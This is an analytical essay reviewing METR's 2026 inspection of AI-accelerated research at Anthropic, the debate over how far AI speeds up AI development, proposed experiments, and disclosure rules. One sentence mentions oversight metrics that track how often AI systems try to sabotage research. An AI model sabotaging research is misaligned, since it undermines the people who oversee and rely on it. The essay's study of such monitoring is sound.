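Taken literally, the guess means that if Anthropic is progressing at twice the old rate, it would progress at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Progress is therefore about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure from METR's estimates.

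Greenblatt's formula shows how much AI would have to help staff to produce that effect. A 1.7-fold pace requires a serial labor acceleration of about 3.7 with his central exponent for labor, and between 2.8 and 11 with the other exponents he considers plausible. The central figure is close to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring and well above Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the same period. AI tools improved considerably between spring and October, so METR's guess is compatible with either estimate.

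The interviews help explain how AI might have sped up the research. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI help they tried far more ideas. A shortage of labor, rather than chips, had limited those experiments.

Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. METR could check this against headcount data, and its estimate implies that hiring and all other non-AI causes together account for about 20% of the current acceleration.

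METR also saw informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. On average, they said Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. By Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold serial labor acceleration would nearly triple the pace of progress, which is at the top of METR's range. But the polls asked how much faster people did their own work, which is not the same as serial labor acceleration.

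METR thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. This agrees with Anthropic's statement in the spring that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human research and that the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly.

An AI share of 80% is harder to reconcile with a steady trend. METR's main analysis gives a single rate of progress for the period since October 2025. If that rate was constant while AI's share of the extra speed grew to 80%, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI help increased. That could happen if a new training method produced quick gains that later ran out. Alternatively, progress may have sped up during the year, with too few models to show the change. The published scores aren't enough to tell which happened, and Anthropic redacted some of the evidence METR used to weigh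 competing explanations.

### One company and no comparison group

METR compared Anthropic with its own past because the control an experiment would need, a similar company whose researchers had no AI help, does not exist. Anything else that changed in late 2025 can therefore be mistaken for an effect of AI.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread on LessWrong, raised a specific version of this problem after METR published its assessment. The rate of improvement of OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, and no such change appeared in Anthropic's models that year. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and this is visible in Epoch's public index without any internal data. Each company therefore had a single doubling, at different times. On this account, Anthropic's acceleration might be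 the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which arrived a year later than at OpenAI.

The pattern raises doubts about METR's attribution, because nobody credits coding agents with the 2024 doubling. OpenAI's researchers also had capable agents by late 2025. If agents alone can double a company's pace, OpenAI's trend should show a second break, unless OpenAI benefited much less from them or something else slowed its progress at the same time.

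Unlike people working from public scores, METR could see Anthropic's reinforcement learning metrics and how much compute went into that training. The late arrival of reinforcement learning also fits METR's own view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about whether that explanation still holds a year later. Comparable internal data from OpenAI would help settle the disagreement, particularly if the data covered a period in which AI assistance grew but training methods changed little.

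Results from Anthropic may not apply elsewhere. Anthropic makes one of the leading coding agents, its staff can use new models before customers do, and it chose to let evaluators inspect it. AI assistance could plausibly be more useful there than at most other companies.

### Bottlenecks and the missing evidence

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so readers don't know which ones METR considered or how close any of them were.

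The finding also assumes the conditions Anthropic expects, including new chips, so it does not test what skeptics predict for a fixed stock of chips. A doubled pace of progress on steadily growing training compute still provides some evidence about software. If software supplied two-thirds of progress at the old pace, as Greenblatt assumes, and compute supplied the rest at an unchanged rate, software progress must have become about 2.5 times as fast for the total pace to double.

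People still lead the work, and METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers described "signs of life", early indications that such contributions could come soon. METR's findings are therefore about people working with AI.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The redacted items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because researchers could combine them with the growth of staff and experiment compute to estimate r for a leading company from its own records. METR published no figures for acceleration or for AI's share at individual stages of training, so readers can't tell whether AI help is concentrated in one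 stage.

Publishing all the evidence might not end the argument. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. But outside experts could have offered interpretations that METR missed.

METR says readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". There are some reasons to trust that judgment. METR had publicly criticized Anthropic's reasoning on the same subject in May, and its 2025 trial had found that AI slowed programmers down. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking for evidence to confirm what it already believed. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions.

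Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. If he is right about that, companies have the most reason to keep secret the most informative evidence about the feedback loop.

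Anthropic also withdrew one part of the inspection midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. That part was meant to check how the company divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety. It would have done little to settle whether software alone can cause an intelligence explosion, since safety and capability experiments both need chips.

### The August risk report

On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It examined what Anthropic had told the public about AI's effect on its research in August. METR had access to the public report and a longer private version.

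The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, saying "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low.

METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is only 1.5% below 2, a difference too small for any available measurement to detect, and METR's own interval for the AECI trend runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

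The wording mattered because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubled pace. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have learned that Anthropic put itself below 2, but not how close its estimate was to 2 or that the company thought it might already be above that.

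## How each side read the METR inspection

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Its policy accepts either an observed or an expected doubling in the pace of progress, and Anthropic relied on an expected one. In an amended securities filing, it said it had based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. So the announcement does not confirm METR's estimate that the pace had already doubled.

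Ajeya Cotra had gone further on November 6, judging from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also argued that AI must be making the company's researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the inspection and saw none of the redacted material.

### From a doubled pace to ten times the labor

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so Cotra inferred that software must account for the extra progress. If software used to supply between half and two-thirds of all progress, it now has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra widened this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

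Better software takes labor and experiment compute. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally and that experiment compute had stayed on its old trend. Under these assumptions, software progress speeds up with the square root of the speedup in labor, so making software progress 2 to 3 times faster requires speeding up labor by 4 to 9 times.

The table starts from software progress that is 2.5 times as fast and changes one assumption at a time.

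| Assumption | Serial labor acceleration needed |
|---|---|
| Labor and compute equally important, everything else as Cotra has it | 6.3 |
| AI caused only a 1.7-fold pace, as METR's guess implies | 4.2 |
| Labor has an exponent of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI | 16 |
| σ is 0.71, as in manufacturing, instead of 1 | 11 |
| Experiment compute is at twice its trend level | 3.1 |

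Cotra's last step raises the estimate to about 10. When software improves faster, researchers also use up the easier ideas faster, so the same amount of labor produces less and less progress. AI's help therefore has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

How much labor acceleration has to grow depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Ho and Whitfill's data for OpenAI, staff grew 2.3-fold a year and compute 3.7-fold. If both matter equally, research effort roughly tripled every year while software improved at a steady rate. If doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress at any moment, effort would have to grow about 15-fold a year for software to keep improving 2.5 times as fast. AI would have to supply the missing factor of five, so labor acceleration would have to rise 25-fold every year. It would go from 6.3 to about 11 after two months and 31 after six.

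Cotra's figure of 10 therefore fits an AI-driven acceleration that began only a couple of months before October. If the acceleration began much earlier, either other causes contributed to it or the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly than the OpenAI data suggest. The second possibility would favor proponents, because it means a higher r.

Cotra found that her estimate lined up "surprisingly well" with the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in Slack polls. This is weak support, because reasonable assumptions give anything from 3 to 16 even before the last step, so a match with one number in that range could easily be luck. The polls also did not cover serial labor acceleration, which is what she estimated.

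### What a sevenfold speed-up would be worth

The most detailed skeptical reply came from Karthik Tadepalli, who had earlier written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's report and used a sevenfold serial labor acceleration to account for its result. On November 22, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that a figure that high was implausible.

His reason is that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, then by Greenblatt's formula Anthropic would rather lose either 91% of its experiment compute or 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. The 98% figure treats a sevenfold speed-up as equal to about 49 times the staff. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both comparisons. For Cotra's tenfold estimate, the same arithmetic gives 94% of compute and 99% of staff.

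OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute or headcount they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli reports that the median answer was 30% of compute or 40% of headcount. He converts this into a serial labor acceleration of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

The gap between 1.3 and 10 is smaller than it looks, because GPT-5.2 was already useful. If it made researchers 1.5 times as productive as they would be with no AI, the OpenAI answers imply a total productivity multiplier of about 2. The 91% figure is also sensitive to the formula. With σ at 0.71, a company whose labor had become seven times as fast would give up about two-thirds of its experiment compute, because it would be harder to get more out of the remaining third. That still sounds like a lot, but less absurd than 91%. Even so,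 the OpenAI survey is better evidence than emoji votes, because respondents compared AI with something whose value they knew.

Tadepalli also suspects that asking for multiples inflates the answers. Someone who says "12 times as productive" might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive". His own review of METR's report took eight hours instead of a working week, a fivefold speed-up, but he does not think AI speeds up all his work that much.

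### The experiments Anthropic could afford

A second objection is that both Cotra's estimate and his own explainer assume experiment compute grew no faster than its old trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as it would have had on the old trend, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, with no change in labor.

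Tadepalli considers above-trend growth in experiment compute extremely likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive should want to give them more chips. He expects this compute to explain roughly as much of the acceleration as AI help does.

The public figures support a smaller effect. Anthropic's compute was growing almost fivefold a year in the third quarter of 2026, after a generous allowance for higher prices. If the old trend was threefold a year and experiments received a constant share of compute, a year of faster growth would raise experiment compute to about 1.7 times its trend level and make progress about 1.17 times as fast. If the old trend was fourfold, progress would be about 1.07 times as fast. Both figures fit within the 1.2-fold pace that METR's guess leaves for everything except AI. For Tadepalli's conclusion to hold, Anthropic would also have had to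 move compute from other uses into experiments. That is possible, but nobody outside the company can check it.

If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI caused some of that acceleration. But in a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips is fixed, so this part of AI's contribution would be missing.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

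The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publicly changed its view the most. Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive model-based forecast in August, Kokotajlo's, was a less than 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large by November.

They now forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo previously gave a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

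The change is striking compared with what Lifland and colleagues forecast in August. Their median dates for an earlier milestone, AI that can take over a company's coding, were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labor uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
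| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold AI-caused pace in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

These dates agree fairly well, but the methods behind them are not independent. Most rely on METR's report or on figures from Anthropic, so an error in one company's data would move several dates together. Davidson's toy model gives a date only if a software intelligence explosion happens, so it cannot be evidence that one will happen.

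The February date comes from a forecasting model that had just failed badly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but could not reach a strong conclusion. Keeping only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate does not fix whatever made those histories rare. When the group also required the histories to show a 1.2-fold pace in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

A result this surprising is also a reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose a forecaster initially gives a figure this high a 4% chance of being true, and METR would report such a figure 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not. The forecaster should then raise that probability to about 25%. Someone who treats the 1.7 as settled needs to trust METR more than that, or have independent reasons to think the old forecast was too low. The group says other evidence also influenced it, though the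 METR report mattered most.

Greenblatt was surprised too. He had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. That matches an estimate Greenblatt had privately given the AI Futures Project by August. He put the *labor* uplift at 1.7, which, by his formula, means progress is about 1.2 times as fast.

Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid acceleration for months and the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. But in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year.

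### Davidson's update on each link

Davidson updated strongly toward early automation of AI research and moderately toward an explosion afterwards, and explained why by going through the loop one link at a time.

Davidson now thinks better models add much more research labor than he had believed. Anthropic's models made about two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, and he would have expected that to add far less labor than it did.

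Even with Cotra's tenfold increase in research productivity, the gain per index point may fall short of Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. Anthropic's models gained about 29 points in a year on the company's version of Epoch's index. If AI's help grew from nothing to tenfold over that year, each point added about 8% to research productivity. That is about half of the 15% the threshold requires, and slightly less than the 9% Cunningham and colleagues had already estimated. However, a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on Epoch's, and the gain per point may have been larger late in the year, as Lifland and colleagues believe.

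The calculation also suggests how Ramez Naam could defend his argument that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, which he published on September 27, before METR's report. Software progress became about 2.5 times as fast, which supports the case for the loop. But on Cotra's assumptions, research effort also grew about twice as fast, which cancels most of that advantage and leaves far less than the fivefold correction needed to rebut him.

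Davidson updated only slightly on the step from more labor to more effort. In his first version, posted on LessWrong on November 12, he wrote that the doubled pace "rules out" strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. On those views, when labor grows faster and compute does not, compute limits the pace and the extra labor makes little difference. Six days later he wrote only that the result counts against the most extreme version of these views.

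His own formula supports the weaker wording. With σ at 0.5, extra labor can at most double the speed of software progress, which is less than the 2.5-fold speed-up behind a doubled overall pace. But a σ of 0.5 could still fit the evidence in two cases. If AI raised the overall pace only 1.7-fold, software had to speed up by a factor of about 2.05, almost exactly the limit. If experiment compute was at twice its trend level, the limit rises to 4, and a 3.3-fold labor acceleration is enough for the full doubling. Only a σ very close to zero is hard to reconcile with the evidence, and even that depends on what happened to Anthropic's experiment compute.

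The result barely tests the views Davidson finds more plausible, which hold that compute caps software progress at several times today's pace. If σ is 0.71, the cap is about 5.5 times the old pace, roughly twice the 2.5-fold speed-up that METR's estimate implies. The result also does not test whether important methods emerge only in ever larger training runs, because Anthropic's runs kept growing. METR found no bottleneck for the coming year. Davidson counts this as slight evidence against such limits, but notes that METR was not confident about it.

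Davidson considers the link from more research effort to better models a bit stronger than before, because METR thinks non-AI factors contributed to progress in late 2025. His first version gave reinforcement learning as an example of such a factor. If the same research effort produced more progress than expected, research was more productive than people had thought. That inference is shaky if the gain came from one new training method, since finding a good method in 2025 does not make the next one easier to find.

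Davidson first argued that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up has to raise their estimate of this third link instead, because something made progress faster. In the revised version, he added an exception if hiring or experiment compute had also sped up significantly. Four days later, Tadepalli argued that experiment compute had done so.

Davidson concludes that the evidence favors accelerating progress but that it "could still go either way". He is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project.

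### Progress on tasks that a program can check

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and readers disagree about how much of AI research consists of them. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host who interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu about their skepticism, thinks most of it does. Earlier in 2026 he expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030. He cites METR's report, but says AI's progress in mathematics was a very important reason for the change.

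Patel writes that current systems are good at finding proofs and counterexamples but poor at inventing new theories. Mathematicians value the theories, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a method makes training cheaper or models smarter. Persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas could therefore take AI further in AI research than in mathematics. As an example, Patel cites an AI researcher who believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas that already existed.

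This is a good answer to skeptics who say that AI lacks originality, but not to those who worry about compute. Checking a finished proof takes little compute, while testing a training method takes chips, and a great many of them if the method works only at large scale. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O’Shei, 2026) makes a similar point about METR's report, arguing that faster engineers prepare more experiments, which shifts the pressure to hardware and to verifying results. O’Shei doesn't estimate when the limit would stop further acceleration, and it evidently had not stopped Anthropic by October.

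Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on the same day as the AI Futures Project's new dates. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a program can verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. METR's finding is compatible with their position, because a doubled pace on verifiable tasks could widen the chasm.

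Tadepalli raises the same issue about what comes after automation. In the AI Futures Project's model, going from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything is another research milestone. People who expect slower change usually dispute this, for example because data from other fields is slow to collect. METR measured nothing at Anthropic that is relevant to that step.

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which he had stopped counting as a frontier company. Its Gemini 4 models caught up with the leaders in the autumn, although its results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to what METR described at Anthropic. He reasons that if AI help determined who led, the companies with the best internal models should have widened their lead. He accepts that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models. A company can also catch up by copying what works,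 so DeepMind's comeback is better evidence against a permanent lead for one company than against a strong feedback loop.

### Disputes about facts and about implications

Cotra and Tadepalli disagree mainly about facts. They use nearly the same formula and would reach similar answers if they agreed on how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers and how much compute those researchers had for experiments. Anthropic has records of the compute, and METR may have seen some of the relevant figures. The dispute over whether Anthropic has already crossed its threshold is also partly about facts and partly about how to read the policy.

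Davidson and the AI Futures Project accept much the same facts but disagree about whether a year in which AI help and chip supply both grew predicts what would happen if only AI help grew. More precise figures for 2026 would narrow the range of possible answers, but Anthropic was buying chips throughout, so its records contain no period in which the loop had to run on software alone.

Some readers also move from one question to the other without saying so. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) usefully distinguishes a jump from an explosion, pointing out that even a one-time doubling of the pace could bring superhuman AI by 2028 or 2029. Linch then suggests that a doubling this year may soon lead to a fourfold speed-up and then an eightfold one. METR measured one doubling. The later ones follow only if the feedback loop is strong enough to keep accelerating research,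 which is the point in dispute.

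## Experiments and disclosures proposed but not carried out

AI help and chip supply grew together at Anthropic in 2026, but an experiment could vary one while holding the other fixed. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several such experiments and listed figures that companies could report.

### The proposals and what became of them

In their November 2025 article, Ho and Whitfill suggested three kinds of experiment:

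- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve AI software.
- Test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.
- Measure how much software progress comes from better training data.

Whitfill and Wu had already announced a plan like the first one in August 2025. They intended to run randomized trials to estimate σ because their company data had given such unstable answers. Their raw-compute estimate of 2.58 fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, when they calculated the price of compute differently. A year later, Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues still listed field experiments inside leading AI companies as future work. Nobody appears to have published results from a trial that randomizes researchers' compute.

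Existing research partly answers the question behind the second proposal. Gundlach and colleagues found that changes made to the transformer after 2017 helped about as much in their own larger runs as in their smaller ones, whereas the benefit of switching to the transformer itself depended on scale. But they tested only very small models and methods that the field had already adopted. Measuring how well small experiments predict large ones also requires data on ideas that looked good in small runs and then failed in larger ones.

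*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that separates the gains due to better data from those due to better models. It suggests repeating the experiment at larger scales, where the balance might differ, and notes that many gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely if data explained most progress, but how much less likely depends on the kind of data. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text gives a one-time gain, whereas AI systems could help design new practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

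*Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* reports a completed trial that varied something close to what these proposals call for. It randomly assigned professionals AI models trained with different amounts of compute. Each year of progress in leading models cut the time the professionals needed for a task by about 8%, and growth in training compute explained about 56% of the reduction. The trial measured how much people in professions other than AI research gain from better models, so it does not show how much AI researchers could achieve with fewer experiments.

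### A trial that could measure σ

Randomizing the labor and compute of human research teams would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labor instead. Suppose each team consists of AI agents running the same model and has four weeks to make a small language model cheaper to train to a fixed standard. The experimenter randomly gives each team 100 or 1,000 GPU-hours for experiments, and either a baseline number of agents or ten times as many. The agents run on separate chips, so extra agents don't use up the GPU-hours for experiments. At the end, the experimenter retrains each team's final recipe several times, so a team gains nothing by repeating a run until it gets a lucky result.

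The table shows how much ten times as many agents would speed up progress, assuming that labor and compute are equally important at the start and that agents don't duplicate each other's work.

| View of how labor and compute combine | Speed-up with 100 GPU-hours | Speed-up with 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Labor replaces compute easily (σ = 2) | 4.3 times | 2.3 times |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
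| Bottom of Davidson's preferred range (σ = 0.83) | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Manufacturing (σ = 0.71) | 2.4 times | 4.1 times |
| Labor cannot replace compute (σ = 0) | none | 10 times |

Skeptics who stress compute expect extra agents to help much more when chips are plentiful, while people who think labor easily replaces compute expect them to help more when chips are scarce. The direction of the difference helps distinguish these views even if labor and compute are not equally important.

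If luck typically changes a team's result by a factor of two, the trial would need about 230 teams of agents for an 80% chance of distinguishing the manufacturing value from Cobb-Douglas. Their experiments would use about 126,500 GPU-hours, costing $190,000 to $380,000 at $1.50 to $3 an hour, plus the cost of running the agents. A well-funded research group could afford that, but could not afford to recruit 230 teams of human experts.

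Davidson's view and the manufacturing view make predictions too close together to separate this way. Using a thousand times the agents on the same 100 GPU-hours would spread the predictions further apart, to about 5 times the speed at the manufacturing value, 10 times at σ = 0.83, and 32 times under Cobb-Douglas. But that many agents may also get in each other's way, which would look like a shortage of compute. Another group could help tell the two problems apart by using the same total agent-hours and GPU-hours over 40 weeks, with a tenth as many agents working at once. If that group got further, the limit on parallel work was part of the problem.

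A high σ would still leave r unknown. Whitfill and Wu also want to estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find. An experimenter could study this by starting some teams from a better training recipe than others. Comparing an old recipe with a current one would fail with AI teams, because the models' training data describes the improvements people made in between, and the models could recall them instead of discovering them.

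Cunningham and colleagues propose an even cheaper method, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. Comparing the product of the first two answers with the third gives σ, and a smaller product means σ is below 1. Doubling is too small a change for this to work well. At the manufacturing value of σ, doubling either input alone makes research 1.38 times as fast, for a product of 1.91, against 2 for doubling both, and nobody can guess precisely enough to detect that difference. If the survey asked about tenfold increases, the product would be 6 and the third answer 10, but few managers have experience of a change that large.

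### What a small trial would miss

In the hypothetical trial, the model that teams try to improve stays the same size, so the result can't show whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu's estimates differed depending on the answer to that question. The experimenter could test each team's recipe on models of several sizes, but testing it at the frontier would require a frontier training run, which Ho and Whitfill acknowledge few organizations could afford. Those that could would also have to leave randomly chosen researchers short of chips while competing with rivals.

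A small trial could test part of the question, whether better AI makes small experiments more informative. An experimenter could give successive models the results of the same small runs and score their predictions for larger ones. If a researcher can predict a large run's result from one a thousandth the size, the compute for one large run is enough for a thousand useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that the ratio of large-run to small-run size doesn't change the conditions for an explosion if it stays constant. If the ratio rises as models improve, the shortage of compute eases with each generation.

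Low-budget trials may also overstate AI's abilities. METR (2026) observes that agents currently outperform people on small budgets but do worse than people on large ones, because agents run out of useful improvements sooner. METR proposes tracking the budget at which people catch up, which it calls the expenditure horizon. A trial with budgets well below that point would test agents where they are strongest.

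A small trial would be better evidence than the historical record in one respect. Much of the past gain in training efficiency came from a few changes that help more in larger training runs, which suggests that progress would slow on a fixed stock of chips. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed amount. Teams in a trial with a fixed compute budget and a fixed target would have a reason to look for them.

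### Fourteen things to measure

Companies could supply a lot of evidence without running any experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and rates how hard each would be to collect and how sensitive it would be to share. Several are about human oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research. The table lists the ones most relevant to the feedback loop.

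| Metric | What it could show | Why it is ambiguous | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Pace of software progress | Larger training runs can also cause it | Low to moderate |
| Results of people, AI, and both together on the same tasks | Whether people still add anything | Depends on the tasks and the people | Low to moderate |
| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Time spent is not output | Low to moderate |
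| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Growth of human labor | Hiring also depends on funding | Moderate to high |
| Compute's share of research spending | Replacement of people by AI | Chip prices and larger runs also change it | Moderate |
| Compute by use, including AI that works inside the company | How much goes to experiments and how much to AI labor | Companies may classify uses differently | High |

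The data in the last row would help most in estimating r and are also the most sensitive. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on a possible intelligence explosion, say that better estimates of r require knowing how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor. Cunningham and colleagues also want data on that split, as well as on the growth of software efficiency inside the companies and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

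In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference, meaning AI that writes code for its staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the starting share, which outsiders would need to judge how much the growth matters. Growth from 0.01% to 1% would hardly affect total research effort, while growth from 0.3% to 30% would mean that OpenAI had moved a large part of its research chips from experiments to AI labor.

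Even a full set of metrics could fail to show the start of an intelligence explosion. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that a single task only people can do, such as setting the direction of research, might hold back progress after AI has taken over everything else. Automating that last task would barely change the metrics but could speed up progress dramatically.

### Better staff surveys

Greenblatt's suggestions in his essay for Redwood Research are easier to carry out. He asked Anthropic to publish its exact survey question, how long people spent answering, and whether the company itself considered the survey meaningful. He also wanted leaders such as Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, to give their own estimates of a precisely defined quantity. Ideally, he suggested, an outside organization would ask the same questions at every company.

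Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about AI forecasting than from a representative sample. Choosing them would reduce confusion about the question, but people interested in forecasting may also share assumptions about how fast AI is advancing. Reporting the two groups' answers separately would show whether the choice of group affects the result.

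Some of this has since happened. Anthropic published more of the question's wording, and METR interviewed staff during its inspection. In METR's own survey of technical workers, only 3% of respondents gave answers anomalous enough to remove, though people can overestimate their gains consistently. OpenAI's question about how much compute or headcount researchers would give up to keep their AI tools is a better model for a shared survey, because respondents describe a trade instead of estimating a multiple.

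Greenblatt also asked Anthropic to publish the reasoning behind its estimate that doubling the pace of progress would take ten times the uplift it saw, or to let a third party review it privately.

### What laws and company policies require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires each large developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, but the description need not include any figures on automation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues say the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of compute, but they don't say it covers the full breakdown they propose.

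Chan and colleagues conclude that current mandatory rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. They cite California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, among others. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard indicators, with the strictest rules for those whose AI is best at AI research.

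Company policies are voluntary and mostly set thresholds. Anthropic's threshold concerns a doubling of the pace of progress. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to a 2024 baseline. Google DeepMind recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Applying such a threshold requires a company to measure something, but not to publish its headcount or how it divides its compute.

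### Secrecy and access for auditors

Companies object that disclosing details of their research would help rivals go faster. Anthropic gave the same reason for redacting METR's findings. The concern is reasonable, because a breakdown of compute would reveal how many chips a company has and how productively it uses them. Many companies had already stopped publishing the compute behind their models in 2024. Even if a company disclosed only the size of an improvement and not the method, rivals would learn that there is something worth looking for.

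Estimating the disputed quantities doesn't require technical details. A company could help outsiders estimate r by publishing growth rates and spending shares, without revealing its methods or total budget. In July 2026 two METR researchers wrote that companies had released a lot of useful data over the previous six months and could release much more. Older figures would be less sensitive and nearly as useful for estimating r, though much less useful for warning that an explosion had begun.

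Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive metrics confidentially to governments, possibly for publication as industry-wide totals. Totals protect companies less when only a few report. If four companies reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the average of the other three. Totals would also hide the differences between companies that researchers need to estimate σ.

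Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider embedding independent auditors in some AI companies, and compare this to US nuclear and bank regulation. The auditors could see the figures for individual companies and check whether they are right. Checking matters because a company might try to avoid government intervention by understating how much it has automated.

Giving auditors access would help a regulator decide what to do but would not by itself settle a scientific argument. METR had unusually good access, and readers still had to take much of its reasoning on trust. Companies could reduce that problem by letting a team of proponents and a team of skeptics analyze the same confidential records and publish their estimates of r and σ, along with the size of the errors.
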